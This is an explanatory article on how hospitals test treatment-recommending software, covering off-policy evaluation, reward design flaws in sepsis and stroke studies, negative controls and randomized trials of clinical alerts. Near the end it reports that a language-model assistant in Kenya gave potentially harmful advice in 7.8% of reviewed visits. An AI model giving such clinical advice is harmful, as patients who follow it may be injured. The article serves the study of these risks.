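A hospital can test a recommender on past patients' records before any new patient follows its advice. Such tests put nobody at risk and can expose many estimation errors. They can expose an unmodeled harm only if somebody recorded it or an expert who reads the case can foresee it, and only if the testers look beyond the outcome that the software optimizes.

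### Accuracy, calibration and net benefit

In the most common test, developers set aside some records before training and later compare the software's predictions with what happened to those patients. This can reveal that a model has memorized its training data or is wrong about a whole group of patients. For the hypothetical clinic, the test would show whether the blood pressure predictions are right, but its result would be the same even if the top regimen doubled the number of falls.

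Good calibration across all predictions can also hide the optimizer's curse. Suppose all 20 regimens lower blood pressure by 10 mmHg, and the software's estimates have a standard error of 3 mmHg. The average estimate is close to 10 mmHg, so the software looks well calibrated. But it recommends the regimen with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 15.6 mmHg. Testers can find this error by checking calibration separately among patients who received the treatment the software would have recommended. They can then count falls in the same group.

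Net-benefit analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, puts a price on unnecessary treatment. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold p, then

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p/(1 − p).

True positives are selected patients who have the outcome, false positives are selected patients who don't, and n is the number of patients. A threshold of 10% implies that missing one case is as bad as treating nine people unnecessarily. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack, and a score selects 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. The net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140/9, or 0.044. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of zero, so the score is worth using.

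This calculation accounts for the harms of treatment only through the threshold, which is the same for every patient. A doctor who knows that the drug causes falls can allow for them by raising p. But if the patients with the highest scores are also the most likely to fall, a single threshold understates the harm to them. An analyst with records of falls could subtract the harm from falls separately for each level of risk, and leave it out of the threshold to avoid counting it twice. The analysis also ignores how past care affected outcomes, so it would have treated the pneumonia patients with asthma as safe to send home.

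### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials to measure how a model behaves when conditions differ from those in its training data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, which stored predictions of length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with the actual stays.

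*TRIAGE* notes that silent running can detect a gradual loss of calibration and changes in the kinds of patients a hospital admits. It can also expose technical failures. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent running cannot directly show how the software would affect clinicians' workload, because clinicians never see the output. For the same reason, it cannot show the harm that would come from a treatment the software recommends but doctors do not give.

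When software runs with its predictions hidden from clinicians, a hospital can decide in advance to record something that old records lack. A clinic could phone patients every month to ask about falls, including those that never led to a hospital visit. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends comparing the hidden predictions with the drugs' observed toxicity as well as their benefits. It also suggests counting how often the software lacks adequate data for a patient.

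*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terminology and reporting in silent trials, and no formal guidance. A claim that software has passed a silent trial therefore means little unless its developers say which outcomes they compared.

### Reviewing disagreements

Clinicians can also read cases where the software's recommendation differs from what the doctor did, and they may notice a harm that no dataset has a column for. This is how Ji and colleagues found the recommendation to restart large doses of fluid for a woman whose doctors were removing fluid, and how reviewers in Boston noticed that some patients needed a blood-pressure drug for a second reason.

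If the software agrees with doctors 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 cases contains about ten disagreements, so sampling only disagreements is more efficient. Suppose 2% of disagreements would expose the patient to a harm that a reviewer could recognize. A sample of 60 disagreements has a 70% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Reviewers who concentrate on the most extreme disagreements will probably find problems sooner, but they need a random sample to estimate how common the problems are.

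Some of the software's disagreements with doctors arise by chance during training. Gottesman and colleagues automatically sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Retraining the software a few times would show which disagreements are stable enough to be worth an expert's review.

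Reviewers can miss a harm they do not expect. The PARSPORT investigators did not predict that IMRT would cause more fatigue, so a panel of radiotherapy specialists comparing IMRT plans with conventional ones might well have missed it.

### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody followed

One common method of off-policy evaluation, weighted importance sampling, estimates a policy's value from patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. It gives the most weight to those for whom the recommended treatment was an unusual choice, because each represents many similar patients who were treated differently.

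The weight for patient i is a product with one factor for each decision:

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would give the patient's actual treatment, aₜ, in state sₜ, and β(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors would. If Rᵢ is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the policy is

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The table applies this to five invented patients and a policy that gives a drug at each of two decisions. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

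| Patient | What the doctors gave | Chance that doctors would give the drug twice | Weight | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug, drug | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | No |
| 2 | Drug, drug | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | Drug, drug | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Drug, nothing | Not needed | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | Nothing, nothing | Not needed | 0 | No |

Three of the five patients (60%) survived. The estimate for the policy is (10 + 4)/18, or 78%. If patient 2 had died, the estimate would have been 22%. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights, which here gives 14/5, a survival rate of 280%. This method is right on average over many datasets, but a single estimate can be absurd. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, such estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude.

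The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would give about as much information:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the five patients, the effective sample size is 18²/(4² + 10² + 4²), or about 2.5. It shrinks quickly as the number of decisions per patient grows. If doctors followed a policy's recommendation 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients would receive the recommended treatment at 13 steps in a row.

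Gottesman and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, of whom an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment would have had only 167 usable patients.

This is a serious weakness in a search for unmodeled harm, because a recommender is most likely to cause new harm where it departs from normal practice, and weighted importance sampling gives those cases little or no weight. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) partly addresses this by evaluating a sepsis policy on 6,928 patients and then separately on those with complex decisions, such as patients for whom the model often found at least four plausible treatments. This can reveal a difference that the overall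 average hides, but each subgroup contains fewer patients.

### Fitted Q-evaluation, and why policies overrate themselves

Fitted Q-evaluation does not discard patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy. It uses all the records to estimate the value of giving dose a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))].

This equation uses the value of π(s′), the dose that the policy under test would give in the next state. The equation that the software uses to learn a policy is the same except that it takes the maximum over all possible next doses. The analyst fits the estimates repeatedly until they are consistent from one step to the next, then averages them over patients' starting states.

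A policy's own estimates tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids much of this problem by making new estimates after the policy is fixed, provided it uses data from different patients. But it does not remove confounding, and if doctors never gave the recommended dose to similar patients, the estimate is an extrapolation.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, August 2026) reports a case in which this method seems to have given the more dangerous of two sepsis models the higher score. One model imitated doctors' doses and took the patient's earlier doses as input. The other used only the patient's measurements. Fitted Q-evaluation valued the first at 65.29 and the second at 63.43, and the first also matched doctors' doses much more closely.

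The researchers then set each patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, leaving everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for stronger treatment when lactate is high. The second model raised its doses by about 10% as lactate rose, while the imitating model cut them by about 15% at moderate to high levels. Ren and Liao think the imitating model had learned this from patients whose doctors withdrew treatment to provide comfort care, which the records did not label.

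Testing how recommendations respond to altered records requires no outcome data, so it can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. However, someone has to know in advance how the recommendation should change. Ren and Liao's result is also less decisive than it looks. They designed the second model to avoid this mistake. The two values differed by less than two points, and each had an uncertainty of about one point. A patient with very high lactate but no other changed measurements may also be unrealistic.

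A single favorable evaluation is weak evidence. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records. The results depended heavily on the evaluation method and on how researchers had defined the problem, and in some experiments random treatment outperformed the learned policies.

### Outcomes missing from the reward or the records

Every off-policy method estimates whatever reward the analyst supplies. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that rewarding only blood pressure targets could lead software to give too much vasopressor and cause long-term harm. That policy would score highly in an evaluation that used the same reward, even with unlimited records and no confounding.

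The analyst can, however, evaluate a policy with a different reward from the one used to train it. For a sepsis policy, the new reward could be −1 for each patient who needs an amputation and 0 for everyone else. Fitted Q-evaluation then estimates how many patients would need an amputation under the policy. This is possible only if the records include amputations.

If past records include an outcome for only some patients, statistical methods may be able to correct for the gaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) deals with outcomes that are more likely to be missing when they are bad, such as answers to a questionnaire that the sickest patients skip. Its method uses what happened next to infer the missing outcomes.

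Suppose patients report good or poor health, and the records show who saw a doctor in the following month. Among patients who answered, 20% of those in good health saw a doctor, compared with 60% of those in poor health. Among patients who did not answer, 50% saw a doctor. If the same rates apply to them, a quarter were in good health, because 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. The method assumes that, among patients with the same health and treatment, those who answered were as likely to see a doctor later as those who did not. It also needs answers from some patients in good health and some in poor health, because the 20% and 60% rates are calculated from those answers.

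### A stroke study in which the gain disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) describes a learned policy that appeared to improve on doctors' treatment until Rhee changed how the reward handled patients' prognosis. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six treatment strategies, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main outcome was disability three months after the stroke, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

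The standard reward subtracted a sixth of a point for each point on this scale, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the policy was slightly better than the doctors. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got clearly worse within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee suspected that the reward mainly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To check, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from facts known at admission, and rewarded only the difference between the prediction and the result. The reward is then a sixth of a point for a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3, and minus a sixth for one with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2, even though the second patient is less disabled. Rhee corrected the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

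| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Same, with prognosis removed from three-month disability | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Same, with prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

The final gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). The same thing happened with disability after one year, where a gain of +0.0133 became −0.0004. Even the largest three-month gain, +0.0101, is worth only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale.

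Subtracting a prediction made at admission would not change the difference between two policies in a perfect evaluation, because it would change both totals equally. The drop therefore suggests that the evaluation had counted differences in prognosis as effects of treatment. The corrected reward also had no separate terms for death or very good recovery, which may explain part of the change. The estimate went from positive to negative and back as Rhee corrected one part of the reward and then the other, which is another reason to distrust such small gains.

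Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. This gap doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, but Rhee cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens that favors fitted Q-evaluation. In that work, it ranked policies well, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the policies' own estimates. Importance sampling was useless for the stroke data because the effective sample size was only 94 of the 44,894 patients.

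Rhee proposes six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on a policy's own estimate if it is at least twice as high.
2. Do not rely on importance sampling if the effective sample size is below 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result.
4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
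5. Compare the result with other causal methods and with direct analyses of clinical outcomes.
6. Check whether the result is stable across subgroups of patients.

The study's best-looking result passed the third check easily and then failed the fourth. Rhee calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain the result. The E-value was 18.37, which seems reassuring, although Rhee used an unusual approximation to calculate it. But the problem was stroke severity, which the hospitals had recorded.

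Rhee derived the checks from this one registry, and nobody has yet validated them elsewhere. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, so software had little room to improve treatment. About 98% of the information about a patient stayed the same between the two decisions, which makes the study a poor test of longer sequences of treatment. Removing prognosis may have hidden up to 27% of a real benefit. Rhee had to leave out about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe on average. Rhee works for JLK, a medical AI company.

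The study shows confounding in the reward, which is a different problem from an omitted harm. If a drug caused stomach bleeding and the patient recovered within three months, the Rankin score would miss it, and removing the effect of prognosis would not reveal it. Only the fifth check could expose such a harm. Rhee analyzed recurrent strokes, deaths and major cardiovascular events directly, and found no significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery). But these analyses compared drugs with each other rather than the learned policy with doctors, and none measured bleeding separately.

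### What the vasopressin study counted

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports OVISS, a study of software that decided each hour whether to add the drug vasopressin to a patient's treatment. All the patients had septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. The researchers trained the software on data from 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

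The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval, 15 to 52). When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical summary of the study, lists what the reward counted:

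| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives another hour | +1 |
| Patient dies | −20 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to at least 65 mmHg over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44. By the same arithmetic, a patient who dies after 100 hours scores 80, far more than the one who recovers in a day. The last item also favors vasopressin almost automatically, because a second vasopressor usually lets doctors reduce the first. The reward counts that reduction whether or not the patient benefits, though less norepinephrine may well be good for the heart.

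Kalimouttou and colleagues also examined two outcomes that the reward did not directly include, although the SOFA score partly reflects both. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of needing dialysis were 53% lower, and the odds of needing a ventilator were unchanged. This is the right kind of check for unmodeled harm, and it found none. But the dialysis result is suspiciously good, because earlier randomized trials of vasopressin had shown little improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line.

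Neither the reward nor these extra outcomes included loss of blood supply to the fingers, toes or gut. If vasopressin caused this harm in 2% of the patients who received it, raising its use from 31% to 87% of patients would increase the number harmed from about 6 to 17 per 1,000. The researchers had no data on survivors' long-term mental or physical function.

The lower mortality is also fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. Its E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor associated with both matching the rule and death, by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each, could explain it entirely. The source of the infection and how soon doctors treated it could be such factors, because the model included neither.

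### Negative controls

A negative-control outcome is one that confounding can affect but the treatment cannot. If the treatment appears to affect it, the comparison is probably biased.

The hypothetical clinic could use falls in the year before patients started their regimen as a negative control. Suppose patients on the top-scoring regimen had 42 falls per 1,000 in their first year on it, while other patients had 22, a difference that could suggest the regimen causes falls. If the same groups had 40 and 20 falls per 1,000 in the previous year, the difference existed before the regimen could have caused it. A negative control can help distinguish a real harm from a false one and can also expose a false benefit, but it cannot reveal a harm that nobody recorded.

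Kalimouttou and colleagues used two controls. They first tested whether matching the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time, and found no clear link (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is a weak test because the severity of a patient's illness hardly affects whether death comes in an odd or an even block, so serious confounding could go undetected.

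The second control was a crude rule that gave everyone vasopressin two hours after shock began. Treatment that matched this rule was not linked to lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This control is more informative because doctors' unrecorded reasons for giving vasopressin early could have biased both comparisons. Its result makes it less likely that any rule favoring early vasopressin would have looked beneficial in these records.

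### Testing directly whether selection concentrates harm

An analyst can use past records to test the hypothesis that stricter selection by score makes an omitted harm more common:

1. Choose recorded harms that the objective omits, before looking at the results.
2. Generate recommendations at several strengths of selection.
3. Estimate how often each harm would occur at each strength, adjusting for differences between patients.
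4. Repeat the analysis with a recommender that chooses at random.

For the clinic, the analyst could draw random sets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 regimens and take the best-scoring regimen from each. The table uses the earlier assumptions, including two extra falls a year per 1,000 patients for each extra mmHg of reduction. The last column shows the results if falls are unrelated to the score.

| Regimens compared | Extra reduction in blood pressure | Extra falls per 1,000, linked to score | Extra falls per 1,000, unrelated to score |
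|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 mmHg | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 mmHg | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.6 mmHg | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 5.6 mmHg | 11 | 0 |

Other systems have similar controls. An analyst could raise ξ in the Boston blood-pressure program, or the number of doses that the language model proposes in the sepsis system of Pei and colleagues. Rhee varied such a control by training stroke policies with five penalties on the estimated value of treatments that doctors had not given. The estimated gain showed no clear trend as the penalty changed, but Rhee did not report harms at each setting.

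A related test groups patients by how far the recommended treatment departs from the usual treatment for similar patients. Within each group, the analyst compares patients who received roughly the recommended treatment with those who received the usual one. If the recommended treatment causes more harm, and the excess harm is largest in the groups where the two treatments differ most, departing from practice is probably dangerous.

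Grouping patients by the gap between the recommended dose and the dose they received is an unreliable way to test a policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against that gap for a learned sepsis policy and found that mortality was lowest where doctors had given the recommended dose. Mortality was also lowest at zero gap for a policy of random treatment and one of no treatment, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest. An analyst who had included a random policy from the start would have noticed this.

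The test needs enough patients on each treatment. If 40 patients per 1,000 fall each year, the standard error of the fall rate is about 3 per 1,000 for a regimen with 3,600 patients, which is small enough to detect 11 extra falls per 1,000. For a regimen with 36 patients, the standard error is about 33 per 1,000, and only one or two falls would be expected in total. Noisy blood pressure estimates push such rare regimens to the top of the ranking, so the records may be least informative about falls on the regimen that the software recommends. If doctors have never prescribed that regimen, past records cannot provide a fall rate for it.

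## What trials and monitoring in use can reveal

A trial can test recommendations that doctors have rarely or never followed. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive care with or without the software, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, even in things nobody recorded, such as how frail a patient looked. If the outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the software is the likely cause. Researchers can detect such a difference without having predicted it or knowing how it came about.

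Trials can reveal a harm only if they record it. PARSPORT revealed extra fatigue because staff graded a standard list of side effects every week. If the hypothetical clinic randomly assigned patients to the top-scoring regimen or to their doctor's choice, but measured only blood pressure, the trial would miss the falls, as the software does.

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or wards

Randomizing individual patients gives the most information per patient, but the same clinicians then treat both groups. A doctor who has seen warnings about some patients' kidneys may start checking everyone's. The two groups' care then becomes more alike, which can hide a harm as well as a benefit.

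Researchers can avoid this by randomizing clusters, such as clinicians, wards or hospitals. Randomizing clusters also helps when one patient's treatment can harm another. If software recommends a broad-spectrum antibiotic, resistant bacteria may spread to a patient in the next bed. In a trial that randomized patients, that neighbor might be in the comparison group, and researchers would count the infection as an outcome of usual care. If they randomized whole wards, they would count most such infections in the software group.

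In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the software and the wards switch it on at different times, in random order. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the software. But patients treated without the software mostly come earlier in the trial than those treated with it, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison.

The table shows an invented example with two wards and 1,000 patients per ward in each period. An epidemic raises mortality under usual care from 2% to 3% and then 4%, while the software prevents a fifth of deaths.

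| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in ward A | 20 | 24 (software on) | 32 (software on) |
| Deaths in ward B | 20 | 30 | 32 (software on) |

In period 2, when the wards differ only in the software, it reduces deaths from 30 to 24. Overall, however, 2.9% of patients die with the software on and 2.3% with it off, which makes the software look harmful. Analysts therefore adjust for the period. The adjustment can still fail if the epidemic hits one ward harder than the other.

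### An alert that delayed treatment

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a stronger warning about this combination at two Philadelphia hospitals, publishing the results in 2010. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist stepped in. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

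The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The new alert succeeded 57% of the time (111 of 194 alerts), compared with 14% under the usual practice (20 of 148). But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because two patients in the new alert's group had waited too long for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

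The measure of success could not reveal this problem because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed scored the same as one who avoided a dangerous combination.

A statistical comparison would not have settled the matter either. Even if the other group had no delays, four delays scattered at random among the 342 alerts would all fall in the new alert's group about 10% of the time. The evidence came from individual cases in which a blocked order directly delayed a drug.

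The ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better than usual practice that withholding it from some patients would be unethical.

### Kidney alerts and deaths in two hospitals

Acute kidney injury often goes unnoticed in hospital because it causes no symptoms. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. For about half the patients, it showed a warning when a clinician opened the record. For the others, it logged the alert without showing it. The warning offered a list of tests but recommended no treatment.

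The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without, so overall the alert seemed neither to help nor to harm patients. But the pattern of deaths differed greatly between types of hospital.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
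|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | About 1 |

If the alerts caused the whole difference in the non-teaching hospitals, they caused about 27 deaths among 379 patients.

There are good reasons to take this difference seriously. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients in those hospitals died, the same share as in the usual-care group, so the death rate among patients with alerts was the unusual one. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk only to 1.58.

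On the other hand, the researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals but chose the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. The most alarming of many possible subgroups usually looks worse than it is, for the same reason that the top-scoring of 20 regimens looks better than it is. As a rough correction, shrinkage lowers the estimated relative risk from 1.82 to about 1.34, if the true value centers on 1 and typically varies by about 20% between types of hospital. That would still be a serious harm, but Wilson and colleagues rightly say that further research must confirm it and that it is premature to blame the lack of teaching.

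Nobody knows how the alerts could have killed patients. Clinicians who saw them ordered intravenous fluids for more patients (38.4% compared with 34.8%), and too much fluid can be dangerous. But fluids did not explain the excess deaths, and neither did changes in drugs, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to take unnecessary action. The excess appeared only when the groups were compared, and a reviewer reading these patients' records one at a time would probably not have blamed the software for any of the deaths.

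The trial's safety monitoring also missed the problem. An independent board assessed the data four times but did not separate the hospitals, so the excess in two of them was not visible in the total. The ethics committees had waived patients' consent because they considered the alert a minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten nonrandomized studies of kidney alerts found benefits for patients, while randomized trials found less benefit and possibly some harm. Hospitals often introduce an alert alongside training and other improvements, so the alert's apparent benefit in a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of those changes.

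Later pooled results are mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis, but no reduction in deaths. More dialysis can be a harm or a sign that doctors treated a dangerous condition in time, and a count of treatments doesn't show which. Alerts may work better when they come with a care bundle, a set of steps for staff to follow. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcome*, found lower mortality with that combination (odds ratio 0.86), but the evidence came mostly from studies without random assignment. The one large randomized trial in their review, with 24,059 patients, found shorter hospital stays but no fewer deaths.

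### Testing whether stronger selection does more harm

The warfarin and kidney alerts each applied a fixed rule and did not search among treatments for the best score, so they were not strong optimizers. They show how trials can detect unplanned harm, but are not evidence that choosing treatments by score concentrates it.

To test that, researchers would have to randomize the strength of selection. The hypothetical clinic could give one group of patients a regimen picked at random from the permitted 20, and another group the top-scoring one. Suppose 40 patients per 1,000 fall each year on an average regimen and 51 on the top-scoring one. The trial would need about 5,600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the best of five regimens with the best of 20 would be more realistic, because doctors would not want to prescribe at random. But the expected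 difference would then be only four falls per 1,000, and the trial would need about 46,000 patients per group.

### Sepsis screening, with fewer deaths and more dialysis

Some trials of decision support have found better outcomes. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. The software warned nurses and doctors of possible sepsis, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, all wards began with the alerts hidden, and every two months five more wards started to see them.

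The analysis covered 60,055 patients. The table gives the main outcome and some of the 11 secondary ones, as Critical Care Reviews reports them. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with screening, after adjustment for time and other factors.

| Outcome | Screening | No screening | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
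| Treatment with vasopressors | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Code blue (emergency call, usually for cardiac arrest) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

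Taken at face value, the adjusted figures mean that for every 1,000 patients, about five fewer would die in hospital and about seven more would start dialysis. Code blue calls and *C. difficile* infections would each rise by one or two per 1,000. Most people would accept these increases in return for fewer deaths, but a report that gave only the main outcome would have left the increases out.

The harms are plausible. *C. difficile*, a gut infection, often follows antibiotic treatment, and 81% of patients who set off an alert received new antibiotics when staff could see it, compared with 72% when they could not. However, across all patients, the two groups averaged almost the same number of days without antibiotics. Some of the extra dialysis may also have gone to patients who would otherwise have died before needing it.

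The benefit depends entirely on the adjustment, because the raw death rates were nearly equal. Patients in the screening group mostly came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Adjusting was therefore reasonable, as in the invented example, but the estimated benefit is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests, and the same caution applies to the estimated harms.

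A physician's critique in Sensible Medicine, *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, calls the benefit minuscule and attributes the code blue calls, dialysis and infections to overtreatment. It also objects that the trial's main outcome included only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of software that automatically alerts a hospital's emergency team when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The alerts were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more callouts. A team that answers more calls has less time for other patients, so an evaluation of such a system should cover all the hospital's patients, not just those who set off an alert.

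### A language-model assistant in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half had an assistant that commented on their notes and plans as they typed. The researchers did not randomize patients because an officer would likely remember the assistant's advice when seeing the next patient.

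Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% of those without. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients with the assistant and 24 without. The trial rules out a large effect on treatment failure in either direction, but not a small one.

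The assistant clearly improved the quality of officers' notes and treatment plans, according to experts who reviewed 2,000 visits. But officers with the assistant did worse on one secondary outcome, identifying slightly fewer patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98). The trial compared many outcomes without correcting for their number, so this difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a 14-day measure of treatment failure would not detect this kind of omission.

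Fourteen patients with the assistant died or went to hospital, compared with 17 without it. Reviewers judged that the assistant had caused none of these events. Their judgment is only moderately reassuring, because the kidney-alert trial suggests that reviewers could miss a harm whose mechanism nobody understands. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

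*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed an earlier version of the assistant and found more cause for concern. Physicians read the records of 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of these, the clinician's final notes included at least some of that advice. In 118 visits, the assistant had removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice. The review identifies possible sources of harm, and the later trial shows that they did not lead to a large rise in treatment failure, but neither study could have detected a small rise in serious injuries.

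### How many patients a trial needs

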